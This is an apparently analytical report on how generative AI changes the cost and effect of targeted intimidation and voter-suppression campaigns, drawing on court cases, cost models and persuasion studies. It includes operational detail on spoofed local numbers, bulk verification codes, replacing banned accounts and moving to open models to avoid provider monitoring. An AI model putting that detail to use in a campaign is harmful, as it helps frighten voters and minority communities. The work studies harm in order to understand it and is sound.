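# Generative AI and Targeted Intimidation and Harassment Campaigns

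## What is a targeted intimidation campaign, and what does it take to run one?

An intimidation campaign is an organised effort to use threats or false warnings to frighten many people into staying silent, fleeing or not voting. In a targeted campaign, the organisers choose recipients by race, religion, sex, age, origin or a stand-in such as postcode (demographic targeting). People ran such campaigns by flyer, postcard, letter and telephone for decades before generative AI, which is software that writes text or produces speech on request.

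Scott Rhodes, then living in Sandpoint, Idaho, ran several intimidation campaigns by phone in 2018. In late August he sent 837 robocalls (calls that a machine dials, or that play a recorded or artificial voice) to Brooklyn, Iowa, a town of 1,549 people, and the places around it. Prosecutors had just charged a Mexican immigrant with murdering Mollie Tibbetts, a student who grew up there. In the calls, a woman's voice speaking as Tibbetts called for killing "them ALL". Tibbetts's father picked up because the number on his phone looked local. In November Rhodes sent 2,023 robocalls to the area around Charlottesville, Virginia, while a court there chose a jury and tried James Fields for the murder of Heather Heyer, whom Fields had killed by driving into a crowd of protesters. In the recording Rhodes claimed that Heyer died of a heart attack, and the judge told prospective jurors to hang up on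 any such call. These details come from *In the Matter of Scott Rhodes* (2021), the order in which the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US phone networks, fined Rhodes $9,918,000. The Ninth Circuit upheld the fine in *United States of America v. Scott Rhodes* (2026).

Rhodes engaged in intimidation, harassment and deception, which are different things. Intimidation means making people afraid in order to change what they do. Rhodes tried to intimidate Ben Olson, publisher of the *Sandpoint Reader*, after the newspaper exposed Rhodes as the man behind earlier robocalls. He sent 750 calls to Olson's town, describing Olson as a "cancer" that people should burn out and urging them to punish his advertisers. Harassment is unwanted contact meant to distress someone, whether or not the harasser wants anything from them. Rhodes demanded nothing of the Tibbetts family, who told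 reporters how much the calls had upset them. Deception means planting a false belief, and it need not be threatening. On the day of the 2020 presidential primary in Texas, robocalls told people that the vote was the next day, according to *Preparing to Fight AI-Backed Voter Suppression* (2024), a brief from the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute.

Campaigns against voters often combine deception and intimidation, because an organiser can frighten someone away from the polls by inventing a penalty. In 1990 the re-election campaign of Jesse Helms, a Republican senator from North Carolina, sent more than 100,000 postcards to Black voters with wrong information about who could vote and a warning that voter fraud carried up to five years in prison, according to HuffPost's *Trump Judicial Pick Disputes Allegation That He Lied To Senate*. The campaign settled with the Justice Department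 and never admitted wrongdoing. In 2018 and 2020, operatives told Latino voters online that immigration officers were patrolling polling places, according to the Brennan Center. In 2020 a federal court ordered the political operatives Jack Burkman and Jacob Wohl to call the recipients of an earlier robocall about postal voting and admit that it contained "false information that has had the effect of intimidating voters", according to the State of Michigan's *Burkman Wohl ordered to correct misinformation from earlier robocalls with new robocall* (2020).

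A message can frighten people with little outright falsehood. In 2006, the campaign of Tan Nguyen, a Republican running for Congress in Orange County, California, mailed about 14,000 letters in Spanish to registered voters with Hispanic surnames and foreign birthplaces. The campaign invited citizens to vote, but warned that illegal immigrants and legal residents who voted could face jail and deportation. It also said that anti-immigration organisations might ask for data from a new government computer system for checking the names of newly registered voters.

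Judge Reinhardt (2012), in *United States v. Nguyen*, found no basis for a charge under California's law against fraudulently telling eligible voters that they cannot vote, since only citizens may vote and the letter's writers had encouraged citizens to do so. Perez, Silver and Flynn, lawyers for the federal government, read the letter less favourably in *Brief for the United States as Appellee*, pointing out that its Spanish word for a legal resident, "emigrado", could also include immigrants who had become citizens. Reinhardt did find a basis for a charge of intimidation. California courts had held that intimidation can work through "manipulation and suggestion", without force, and here a candidate's campaign had threatened immigrant voters with exposure and had picked out people likely to support his opponent.

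That was enough for a search warrant, which requires only a fair probability of a crime. Prosecutors never charged anyone over the letter, and Nguyen went to prison for misleading the investigators. Still, Reinhardt's reasoning relies heavily on the mailing list. If the same letter had gone to every household in the county, it might have passed for a clumsy reminder of the rules.

### The five parts of a campaign

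The government's brief describes the Nguyen mailing, which did not involve AI, from first draft to post office. The mailing had everything an organiser needs: a list of people, a message, a voice or format to present it in, a means of delivery, and some way to hide who sent it.

The list came from a data broker, a company that collects and sells personal records. Nguyen paid a political-data firm for the records of newly registered voters in his district who had Hispanic surnames and were born abroad. Brokers' files typically cover people such as campaign donors and magazine subscribers. If a file lacks the trait an organiser cares about, software can often guess it. In *FBI, Justice Department investigating racist mass texts sent following the election* (Alexander and O'Brien, 2024), Cori Faklaris, a software researcher at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte, says that personal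 data sells fairly cheaply in some places online, and that machine-learning programs can easily infer a phone owner's likely race by combining that data with details such as home address and past purchases.

Other organisers used cruder proxies to choose their targets. Rhodes rang numbers whose area code and next three digits belonged to Brooklyn. The FCC found from Burkman and Wohl's emails that they gave their dialling companies zip codes. In one of those emails Wohl proposed "black neighborhoods", according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *NY AG settles with robocall company in ongoing voter intimidation lawsuit*, a law firm's summary of the New York attorney general's case. Lists that use surname as a proxy for ethnicity, or zip code as a proxy for race, always include some people outside the intended group and miss some inside it.

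People wrote the messages, and each campaign used only a few. Nguyen's campaign adviser, Roger Rudman, had the idea for the letter, and the two men argued over the wording by email. Nguyen doubted the paragraph about the computer system and suggested replacing it with a story about a deported Mexican voter. Somebody then translated the letter into Spanish. The result was one text for 14,000 people. Rhodes tailored his messages a little more, using a new script for each town and each news story, but within a campaign the FCC's staff heard the same recorded statements from call to call. Neither man attempted much personalisation, which means changing a message to fit its recipient and ranges from inserting a name to rewriting the whole text.

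The voice or format is meant to make the recipient believe the message comes from someone who matters. Nguyen's campaign used blank letterhead from the California Coalition for Immigration Reform, an anti-immigration group, and added a signature and a picture of an eagle. Rhodes used impersonation. Besides the fake Tibbetts, his recordings included a fake Oprah Winfrey, for voters in Georgia while the real Winfrey was campaigning there, and a fake Andrew Gillum, then a candidate for governor of Florida. He made the recordings in 2018, before computer voice imitation was cheap, so he depended on whatever performance he could get.

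Delivery was the easiest thing to buy, because ordinary businesses need it too. A mass-mailing company mailed the Nguyen letters. Rhodes used a commercial platform that dials the numbers on a customer's list and plays a recording. He placed 34,277 calls on it in 2018, and the FCC checked 6,455 of them. Similar services send bulk texts for marketers, and some apps provide free phone numbers. TextNow, a Canadian provider of such numbers, acknowledged that people had used one or more of its accounts to send some of the racist texts that Black Americans received in November 2024.

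The last requirement is concealment. Nguyen's associate ordered the mailing under the name "Mark Lam". Rhodes hid his identity by spoofing, which means making a call or text show a false number. He chose numbers that looked local, which also helped with delivery because people are more likely to answer a call from their own area. Both disguises worked better on recipients than on investigators. The owner of the mailing firm told state agents that Nguyen himself had called to hurry the order along, and the dialling platform gave the FCC records of an account and monthly bills in Rhodes's name, with his address.

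### What language models and voice cloning add

A language model is a program that has learned from an enormous amount of text to predict which words are likely to follow others. A user types a request in ordinary language, and the program writes new text to fit it, such as a dental appointment reminder in Spanish for a patient who dreads the dentist. Given notes on a hundred patients, it will write a different reminder for each. Voice-cloning software has similarly learned from recordings of many speakers how voices differ. With a sample of one person talking, it can read any typed text aloud in a voice that sounds like that person's.

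Generative AI directly affects the message and the voice. A language model can do the drafting and translating that Nguyen's circle did by hand, so there is no longer a reason to send everyone the same message. The Brennan Center noted that earlier foreign influence operations had often relied on mass-duplicated messages with mistranslations and misused idioms, and expected generative AI to reduce those flaws. Voice cloning can also replace a human impersonator.

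Generative AI helps much less with the list, the delivery and the concealment, as the best-known American case shows. In January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, organisers directed about 10,000 robocalls to residents they believed were likely Democratic voters. An AI imitation of President Biden's voice urged them to "save" their vote for November, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire (2025). The Justice Department's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2024) summarises the complaint of the voters who sued. According to the complaint, Steve Kramer, a political operative, provided the script and a list of likely Democrats and hired Paul Carpenter to make the recording. Kramer then had a calling company dial the numbers and display the mobile number of a former chair of the state Democratic Party. On that account, AI produced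 only the voice, and the rest was done with the sort of equipment Rhodes had used six years before.

The division is not exact. Inferring race from purchases, as Faklaris described, also uses AI, though an older kind that sorts data and generates nothing. Language models that can operate other software may take on clerical work such as tidying a spreadsheet of names. The Brennan Center also foresaw systems that would connect a synthetic voice to an automatic dialler and hold a conversation, composing the message as they spoke and adjusting it to each voter's replies. But the organiser would still need names and numbers to start from, and a company to carry the calls. Nguyen and Rhodes found that the businesses supplying these tend to keep records of their customers.

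### Why targeting a group differs from harassing one person

An abusive caller with a grudge against one woman frightens her and probably her family. When organisers choose people because they are Black or Latino, or because they live where a trial is taking place, others who fit the description learn that they could be targets too. The message can therefore frighten many people who never receive it.

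Rhodes's calls about Olson were unusually explicit about using the people called to intimidate others. He called the townspeople of Sandpoint, most of whom he had no reason to frighten, and asked them to "send a message to the rest" of what he called Olson's leftist circle. In Brooklyn, he told the FCC, he expected residents to be receptive to his message. Immigrants nearby who never got a call could still hear about it from a neighbour or a newspaper. In Charlottesville, he argued that no juror had reported receiving the recording. The FCC replied that the law depends on intent to harm, and the judge had in any case thought it necessary to warn the whole jury pool.

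People who receive a message targeted by race also learn that a stranger has sorted them by race. Robert Greene, who teaches history at Claflin University, a historically Black institution in South Carolina, heard about the November 2024 texts from his students. He described the worry to Alexander and O'Brien as a question: "What else do they know about me personally?" A student who received no text could reasonably ask the same thing, since whoever had her classmates' numbers might also have hers.

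It is hard to say how far such fear spreads. The evidence in these cases is testimony from a professor, a bereaved family and the mother of a girl who got one of the 2024 texts, plus one judge's precaution. Nobody surveyed the people who only heard about the messages. Lawsuits do not fill this gap. Section 11(b) of the Voting Rights Act of 1965 makes it unlawful to "intimidate, threaten, or coerce" voters or to attempt it, and the Justice Department stressed in the New Hampshire case that a plaintiff need not prove that anyone stayed at home. Court records therefore include a lot about what organisers sent and to whom, but little about what recipients and their neighbours did next.

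## How much do language and voice models lower the cost?

The cost of a mass-messaging campaign is roughly:

Total = fixed costs + number of recipients × (writing + delivery) + cost of replacing blocked accounts

An organiser pays the fixed costs once, however many people are targeted. These cover the list of recipients, a phone number to send from and any special software. Writing and delivery are costs per recipient. There is also a replacement cost, because phone companies and online platforms close accounts that send abuse, and an organiser who wants to carry on has to get new ones. Generative AI mainly cuts the cost of writing, so the saving depends on how much an organiser would otherwise have spent on it, which for most past campaigns was almost nothing.

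### A worked example with 85,000 recipients

Burkman and Wohl robocalled roughly 85,000 voters in five states in 2020, according to Michigan Public's *They ran a voter suppression scheme. Now they're sentenced to register voters*. Suppose an organiser wants to send a 300-character text to the same number of people. A writer who earns $20 an hour and spends three minutes on each text costs $1 per text.

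AI companies charge for language models by the token, a chunk of text about four characters long in English. *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6* gives the price of OpenAI's cheap model Luna, from July 30, 2026, as $0.20 per million tokens read and $1.20 per million written. If the model reads 500 tokens for each message (instructions plus a few facts about the recipient) and writes 100, each message costs about a fiftieth of a cent, and all 85,000 cost $18.70.

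Twilio, an American company that sends texts for businesses, charged $0.0083 to deliver each 160-character segment in November 2026. The recipient's phone company adds a fee of $0.0035 to $0.005 per segment. With T-Mobile's fee of $0.0045, a two-segment text costs 2.56 cents to deliver.

| Way of writing | Writing | Delivery | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| One script for everyone, by hand | $1 | $2,176 | $2,177 |
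| One script for everyone, by model | under 1 cent | $2,176 | $2,176 |
| 85,000 separate messages, by hand | $85,000 | $2,176 | $87,176 |
| 85,000 separate messages, by model | $19 | $2,176 | $2,195 |

The table leaves out fixed costs and the cost of replacement accounts. If all the messages use one script, using a model saves a dollar. If each message is written separately, a model cuts the cost of writing by a factor of about 4,500 and the cost of the whole campaign by a factor of about 40, and delivery rises from 2.5% of the total cost to 99%.

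The $87,176 campaign is mostly hypothetical, though. Writing those messages would take one person about two years of full-time work, and organisers like Rhodes and Nguyen attempted nothing similar. An organiser with about $2,200 could already reach 85,000 people with a single script. With a language model, the same budget now covers a different message for each person.

Writing the messages could cost several times more than this estimate. OpenAI's larger model Terra costs ten times as much as Luna, which would bring the bill to $187. Some models also write out long reasoning before they answer, and the customer pays for those tokens too. At 1,000 tokens per message instead of 100, the bill would be about $110 with Luna and $1,100 with Terra, both less than the cost of delivery.

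Delivery prices, by contrast, are rising. T-Mobile raised its fee per segment from $0.0030 to $0.0045 on January 29, 2026, according to Twilio's *T-Mobile Messaging Carrier Fee Changes January 2026*. If all 85,000 recipients were T-Mobile customers, the increase would add $255 to the bill, more than 13 times the cost of writing all the messages with Luna.

The delivery cost is the less reliable part of the estimate, because Twilio's prices are for businesses that follow its rules. Someone sending threats would have to deceive Twilio or use another service, such as the apps offering free phone numbers that were used to send some of the racist texts of November 2024. With another service, the organiser pays less to deliver each message but more to replace closed accounts.

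Online platforms usually text a code to a phone number before they open an account, and vendors sell access to these codes in bulk at prices that University of Cambridge researchers track publicly. *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (University of Cambridge, 2025) reports average prices of $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $4.93 in Japan in the year to July 2025. The researchers attribute Japan's high prices to the cost of SIM cards and to rules requiring photo identification. The worldwide average for WhatsApp was $1.02.

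WhatsApp does not charge ordinary users per message, so replacing accounts would be nearly the whole cost of delivery there. If each account lasted for 100 messages, an organiser would need 850 accounts, for $867; if each lasted for ten, the cost would be $8,670. These survival figures are illustrative, but in both cases the accounts cost far more than the writing. The real price of accounts is also higher than the advertised one. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts through one large vendor, they succeeded 21% of the time.

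### What mail merge could already do

For decades, word processors have had mail merge, which fills the blanks in a template from a spreadsheet. An organiser could write one letter and use mail merge to produce 85,000 versions, each with the recipient's name, street and polling place. Threats that address the recipient by name were therefore already cheap, and generative AI has hardly changed their cost.

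Phishing means tricking people by message into clicking a link or giving up a password. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) sorts it into three grades of personalisation. At the lowest, the sender knows little or nothing about the recipient and sends something like a reminder to update software. A "semi-personalized" message draws on where someone works or studies, and in what field. A "hyper-personalized" one draws on recent projects, particular interests and the names of colleagues.

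Mail merge can produce the lowest grade, and much of the middle grade if the spreadsheet has a column for employer or university, but not the highest, which requires somebody to find the facts and write sentences that make sense of them.

A language model can vary the wording of each message as well as the facts about the recipient. Mail-merged letters all follow the same template, and investigators have often exposed organised propaganda by spotting identical wording across accounts. A model can also write in other languages and dialects at no extra cost. An organiser like Nguyen could now send Vietnamese to one household and Spanish to the next, in a formal or chatty style. In 2023 Micah Musser, then at Georgetown University, thought that models might still struggle to sound like a member of a small community.

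Unlike mail merge, a language model can answer whatever the recipient writes back. The University of Cambridge cites a study that found 1,140 accounts on X using generative AI to hold automated conversations. In the worked example, five more texts to one person would cost about 13 cents to deliver and well under a cent to write. An organiser could therefore afford to keep pestering the few hundred people who answered, but not all 85,000.

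### The cost of checking what the model writes

The $19 figure assumes that nobody reads the messages before they are sent. Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, thought most propagandists would want human review and calculated how it would affect the savings.

Musser started with the cost of short social media posts written by hand, using press reports and job advertisements from Russian propaganda outfits. They suggested wages of $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and an output of 5 to 25 posts an hour, which averages out at about $0.44 per post. Having a model write a post cost about a cent. A propagandist who reviews the model's drafts saves money whenever

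(w / αL + IC) / p < w / L

The hourly wage is w and L is the number of posts a person can write in an hour, so the right-hand side is the cost of a post written by hand. On the left, α is how many times faster a person can review a draft than write one, IC is the price of generating a draft with the model, and p is the share of drafts good enough to use. Dividing by p accounts for the drafts the reviewer throws away.

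Generating a draft costs very little, so a model saves money roughly when α, the speed of reviewing relative to writing, is greater than 1/p, where p is the share of drafts that are usable. If reviewing is four times as fast as writing, the model saves money once more than a quarter of its drafts are usable.

Because nobody had good measurements of α for propaganda, Musser took a range of 2 to 10 from studies of programmers using AI, then drew 10,000 random combinations of the uncertain values. On average, the model started to save money when 25% of its drafts were usable, with a 95% interval from 12% to 51%. If 75% were usable, the cost of content fell by about two thirds, which saved about $3 million on a campaign of ten million posts. A very reliable model could save at most around 70%.

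If the $20-an-hour writer in the worked example can review drafts six times as fast as they could write them, and three quarters of the drafts are usable, each finished message costs about 22 cents. All 85,000 then cost about $18,900. The campaign still costs about a quarter as much as one written by hand, but labour is again the largest cost, at nearly nine times the cost of delivery.

People sending threats may not check what a model writes, since some propagandists evidently don't. Musser mentions networks of Twitter accounts that posted ChatGPT's standard refusal message, apparently because nobody had looked at the output. A strange post would do more harm to a propagandist running a believable fake persona than to someone sending anonymous threats, so an intimidation campaign could probably tolerate more errors. That is a guess about organisers' standards, which Musser's model does not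 settle.

Musser also included the cost of getting caught by the AI company, which might notice the misuse and close the account. Musser assumed that each detection takes up between half an hour and two hours of someone's time. If the company caught one message in every thousand, an organiser who generated 85,000 messages would lose about 85 accounts and, at $20 an hour, about $2,100 of working time. That is roughly as much as delivery would cost, and more than a hundred times the $19 that the company would charge for the writing.

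The organiser can avoid monitoring by switching to an open model, which anyone can download and run without supervision. Musser estimated that if the best open model were 90% as good as the monitored one, even ideal monitoring would add less than $250,000 to the cost of ten million posts.

Musser's wage data came from a few reports about Russian operations, and the study covers only the cost of content. Musser says that maintaining a large network of fake accounts often costs more than writing the posts. Musser is also cautious about whether low costs lead propagandists to use the tools. Russia was slow to use faked video against the West in the 2010s, although some analysts had expected a flood of it. Musser suggests that propagandists respond more when tools become easy to use than when they become more capable.

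### Researching each recipient

The largest savings come when the organiser wants to know something about each recipient. Heiding and colleagues recruited 101 people through flyers and emails around universities, told them to expect marketing emails, and randomly assigned them to four groups. One group got an ordinary spam email, and 12% clicked the link. Human experts wrote the email for another group, and 54% clicked. An AI system researched and wrote the emails for the other two groups. When it worked without human help, 54% clicked, and when a person could correct its work, 56% clicked.

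The system searched the web for each person, wrote a profile and then wrote an email based on it. The profile was accurate and useful in 88% of cases, and in 4% it described the wrong person. To compare costs, the researchers did the same work by hand for four people. It took them about 23 minutes to research each one and another 10 to write the email. The AI system did it for about four cents.

At four cents per person, the cost for 85,000 people is $3,400. Doing the work by hand would take about 48,000 hours, or roughly $960,000 at $20 an hour. This is the only kind of message in the example for which the AI costs more than the phone service.

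The real gap may be smaller. The participants had told the researchers their university and field, which made it easier to find the right person. An organiser starting from a purchased list of phone numbers would probably make more mistakes, and even a 4% error rate would mean 3,400 people getting messages about somebody else. The experts also wrote a single email for their whole group of about 25, offering places on research projects. It did as well as the individually researched AI emails, so the extra research made no difference at that scale. Heiding and colleagues argue that one email would not work on a larger and more varied group, which seems likely, but they did not test it.

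They estimate that building their system also took 260 hours of work, or $16,120 at a machine-learning engineer's wage. That would be by far the largest cost in the worked example, and it would make the approach pointless for a list of a few hundred people. The estimate assumes a person doing the engineering in 2024, and an organiser who found or bought a finished tool would pay much less.

Heiding and colleagues used that figure to estimate when automated phishing pays. They assumed that each successful fraud brings in $136, that between 0.6% and 7.9% of clicks lead to a successful fraud, and that the fraudster could otherwise earn an average Russian wage of $5.47 an hour. At the highest rate, a fraudster needs to target 2,859 people to do as well as in an ordinary job. That number rises to 10,213 at the middle rate of 2.35% and to 54,123 at the lowest.

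The comparison with human fraudsters overstates the AI's advantage, because Heiding and colleagues counted 30 minutes of expert time for every recipient even though the experts in the trial wrote one email for everyone. The researchers also left out the time it takes to turn a click into money, and they acknowledge that their profit estimates are probably too high as a result.

### Calls that can hold a conversation

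A recorded message, like a shared script, only has to be made once. Making the fake Biden message in New Hampshire, for example, would have cost the same whether it went to 100 people or 100,000. Voice cloning therefore saves the price of one impersonator, however long the call list is. But if the voice has to listen and reply, the organiser pays for every minute of every call.

Fang, Bowman and Kang (2024), in *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams*, measured the cost of such calls. They connected OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model that can speak and listen, to a web browser and instructed it to carry out five common phone scams, with one of the researchers playing a gullible victim. The AI had to persuade the victim to reveal information such as a password or gift card code, and in some cases also log in to a real website and move money.

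They ran each scam five times, and 36% of the attempts worked. Successful calls lasted between 77 and 183 seconds. For four of the scams, a successful call cost between $0.12 and $0.28. The fifth, a bank transfer, cost $2.51, mostly because the model had to read the bank's long web pages. These figures don't include the cost of failed attempts.

An automated call meant only to frighten someone doesn't involve reading web pages, so the four cheaper scams are the better guide to its cost. They cost between 6 and 15 cents a minute, so 85,000 one-minute conversations would cost between $5,000 and $13,000. Human callers at $20 an hour would cost about $28,000, not counting the time they spend dialling and waiting. Automation would therefore cut the cost by a factor of two to six, far less than for text. This comparison leaves out the difficulty of finding dozens of people willing to threaten strangers,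 and the risk that one of them goes to the police or a newspaper. Together, these may matter more to an organiser than the wages.

### How fast prices are falling

These costs will keep changing. Roodman and Bye (2026) of Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, estimate in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year. They tracked the cheapest way to reach a given score on each of five standard tests covering mathematics, science and games.

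In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, Luna, the model in the worked example, did equally well for $0.0004 a question. The price of a given level of performance falls fastest just after a model first reaches that level, at 66% a quarter, and the decline slows to about 32% a quarter two years later.

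Other estimates are lower. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), which uses 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models, finds that the price of the same model fell by only about 10% a year. Adjusted for quality, prices roughly halved each year. The price per completed task stopped falling because newer models use many more tokens to do the same job.

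Roodman and Bye's approach fits short threatening texts better, because an organiser can choose the cheapest model that writes well enough and doesn't need one that reasons at length. But it hardly matters which estimate is right. If prices fell 13-fold again over the next year, the cost of the writing in the worked example would drop from $19 to about $1.50, and the campaign would still cost nearly $2,200.

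Falling prices matter more for researching recipients and for live conversation, where AI charges are still a large share of the total cost. Heiding and colleagues paid four cents to research and write each email in 2024. That would now be under a cent if prices had fallen at Zhu's quality-adjusted rate, and a small fraction of a cent at Roodman and Bye's. On Zhu's per-task measure, the cost might not have fallen at all.

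### Where fraud differs from intimidation

Two of these three studies are about fraud. Their profit results do not apply to intimidation, but their cost figures should apply fairly well, since researching, writing to and reaching someone takes much the same work whether the aim is to rob or scare them.

A fraudster's average income per recipient is the payoff multiplied by the chance of a click and the chance that a click leads to money. On Heiding and colleagues' middle assumptions, that is $136 × 54% × 2.35%, or about $1.72. As long as a message costs less than that, the fraudster gains by sending more, and the income from one batch pays for the next. An intimidation campaign usually brings in no money, so the organiser has to fund it and stops when the budget or enthusiasm runs out. Heiding and colleagues left out phishing meant to cause disruption because they could not easily put a price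 on it.

Fraud is also harder to complete than a threat, because the recipient has to believe the message and then do something, such as click a link or read out a code. In the bank transfer that Fang and colleagues tested, the AI needed 26 separate actions on the bank's website. Many of the failures in their experiment happened because it misheard a username or password. These obstacles don't apply to a threat, which can do its harm when the recipient reads or hears it, without a reply. The same system could therefore probably deliver a frightening call much more often than the 36% of the time it succeeded at fraud.

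Measures of success differ for the same reason. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) compared how suspicious AI-written and real phishing emails seemed by having a separate group of people rate each kind, mixed with harmless emails. That is a sensible test of fraud, because a suspicious recipient does not pay, but a threat from an obviously fake address can still frighten its recipient. False warnings are closer to fraud, because a notice telling people that they will lose their benefits if they vote works only on those who believe it. Evidence that AI-written emails look convincing is therefore relevant to such warnings.

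The cost of persuasion is another imperfect comparison. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) used simulations to estimate that persuading a voter with a chatbot costs $48 to $74, compared with $100 through traditional campaigning. Most of the difficulty was getting people to see the chatbot's messages. Someone sending threats also has to reach people, but does not have to hold their attention or change their minds.

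An intimidation campaign can also be small, like Rhodes's 837 calls to the Brooklyn area. At three minutes each, one person could write 837 separate messages unaided in about 42 hours, so a language model would save the organiser about a week's work.

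## Do tailored threats work better than generic ones?

Language models write personalised messages so cheaply that an organiser loses little by sending them. Whether the organiser gains anything depends on whether personalised messages affect people more than generic ones, and on whether threats change behaviour at all. Threats can also harm people who do not change their behaviour, and turnout figures would not show that harm. Researchers have run large experiments on AI-written persuasion but cannot ethically do the same with threats, so most of the evidence on fear comes from what politicians and campaigners have done to voters.

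### What personalisation adds to persuasion

Microtargeting is tailoring campaign messages to small groups or individuals. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) tested it with GPT-4 on 8,587 people. Participants supplied up to nine facts about themselves, such as age and party, and GPT-4 wrote messages of about 200 words on four issues, including sanctions on China and support for NATO. Some people read a message tailored to their own details, while others read one tailored to the wrong details or the best generic message GPT-4 could write.

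The generic message moved opinion by 6.20 percentage points compared with a control group, the personalised one by 4.83 and the wrongly personalised one by 3.12. The gap between the generic and personalised messages could easily be chance, but the gap between the generic and wrongly personalised ones probably isn't. Messages that GPT-4 based on nine attributes did no better than messages based on one.

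Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found a similar result among 1,862 Americans on immigration and 1,819 on whether teachers should bring their politics into the classroom. They compared a generic message, a personalised message and two kinds of six-turn conversation. All four shifted opinion by roughly 2.5 to 4 points, and neither personalisation nor conversation was clearly more persuasive than the single generic message.

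*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of personalised persuasion, with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Its methods ranged from telling the model what the participant thought and why to training it on conversations labelled with people's personal details. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than one point. A model told only to be persuasive moved people by 8.34 points, and telling it to fill the conversation with facts and evidence raised that to 10.60, a gain about five times as large as the average gain from personalisation.

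These results are more compatible than they first appear. Argyle and colleagues designed their experiments to detect differences of two points or more, so they would have missed an advantage of 0.43 points. Hackenburg and Margetts's estimate is uncertain by about two points in either direction, so it is consistent with a small gain as well as a loss. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), they agreed with their critics that the experiment did not show that personalisation is useless, and said they expected other studies to find an advantage.

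Some studies have found that tailoring makes political ads more persuasive. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, found that ads matched to the reader's personality persuaded better than ads that were not. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, found that matched ads kept their advantage even when shown with a pop-up warning. Data on personality is harder to buy than data on age or race, though. Simchon and colleagues describe software that infers personality from what a person reads, and a purchased list of phone numbers doesn't include people's reading habits.

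Personalising a message wrongly reduces its effect more than personalising it correctly increases it. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) tested AI-written appeals for donations in two studies. Correctly personalised appeals raised more money than generic ones in the second study but not in the first, while appeals personalised for the wrong sort of person did worse than both in each study. If a correctly personalised message gains 0.43 points over a generic one, as in the largest test, and a wrongly personalised one loses 3.08, as in Hackenburg and Margetts's experiment, then personalising helps only when fewer than about one message in eight goes to someone who doesn't fit the description. This is a rough guide at best because the two figures come from different experiments, but an organiser who guesses ethnicity from surnames, or race from zip codes, could easily be wrong more often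 than that.

### How models write for men, women, the young and the old

When an organiser gives a model only a recipient's age and sex, the model has to fill in the rest from what it has learned about such people in general. In *Who Gets Which Message?*, Islam (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama-3.3 and Mistral-Large-2.1 for short messages promoting either fossil fuels or clean energy, aimed at men or women in one of four age groups. The main test covered 1,320 messages, 440 from each model, for which Islam also specified an American region and a theme such as patriotism or the economy.

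One measure was how certain each message sounded:

M = (C − H) / (C + H)

The score compares the number of words such as "will" and "must" with the number of hedges such as "might" and "could". A message with only certain words scores 1, and one with only hedges scores −1. On average, all three models used more hedges than certain words, and the gap was larger when they wrote to women. GPT-4o averaged −0.06 for men and −0.19 for women, Llama −0.18 and −0.32, and Mistral −0.14 and −0.26.

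Islam added this score to two others, one for verbs that present people as taking charge and one for direct commands. On the combined index, GPT-4o and Llama wrote more forcefully to men. Mistral showed no clear difference overall, though it gave women more commands. In a smaller test of 48 messages, with no region or theme, the models used warm words such as "kind" and "caring" far more for people over 65 than for everyone else, but the sample is too small to reliably estimate the size of that difference.

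Hackenburg and Margetts gave a similar explanation, among others, for their own result. Companies train models to give answers that people approve of, which may push a model towards a single typical view of each group, so that a message written for a young Democrat reads as a caricature of one. Islam's results are consistent with this, but the study measured the wording of messages rather than their effect on readers, covered only climate, and did not vary race. Its results do not show that a model would soften a threat to a woman.

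### Why fear may not follow the same pattern

A threat has to make the reader believe that someone might act on it, whereas persuasion experiments measure whether readers come to agree with a message. Personal details can make a threat more believable in a way they can't help an argument about NATO, because a stranger who mentions a person's street has shown that he could find the house.

The persuasion experiments may have tested the wrong kind of personalisation for understanding threats. In them, GPT-4 used people's attributes to choose arguments and tone. In a threat, one correct fact about the recipient may matter more than how well the message is written, and mail merge is enough to insert one. A wrong fact would weaken the threat by showing that the sender doesn't know the recipient. This argument is based on how threats work, and none of the persuasion experiments tests it.

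Covert persuasion can work much less well than an open attempt. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) had 3,160 Americans use a chatbot that the researchers had built. For some of them, it quietly argued against their own view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. After eight weeks, their views had moved by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary). Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single conversation that was openly meant to persuade them, and their views moved by 0.36 standard deviations. In a hypothetical ballot, the covert chatbot would shift one voter in a hundred, and the open conversation would shift 21.

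The covert version had little effect partly because the chatbot often didn't mention the subject. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the site, 40% of the people in that group never saw the chatbot bring it up. A threatening text avoids that problem, since the recipient only has to read it.

Most of these experiments also measured opinions, whereas intimidation campaigns aim to change behaviour. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, recruited 14,779 British adults and had AI models urge them to sign real petitions under their own names. A conversation of about seven minutes raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. Across 15 combinations of model and instructions, a chatbot's effect on opinions was almost uncorrelated with its effect on signing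 (a correlation of 0.05). Supplying facts about the issue changed opinions the most and increased signing the least.

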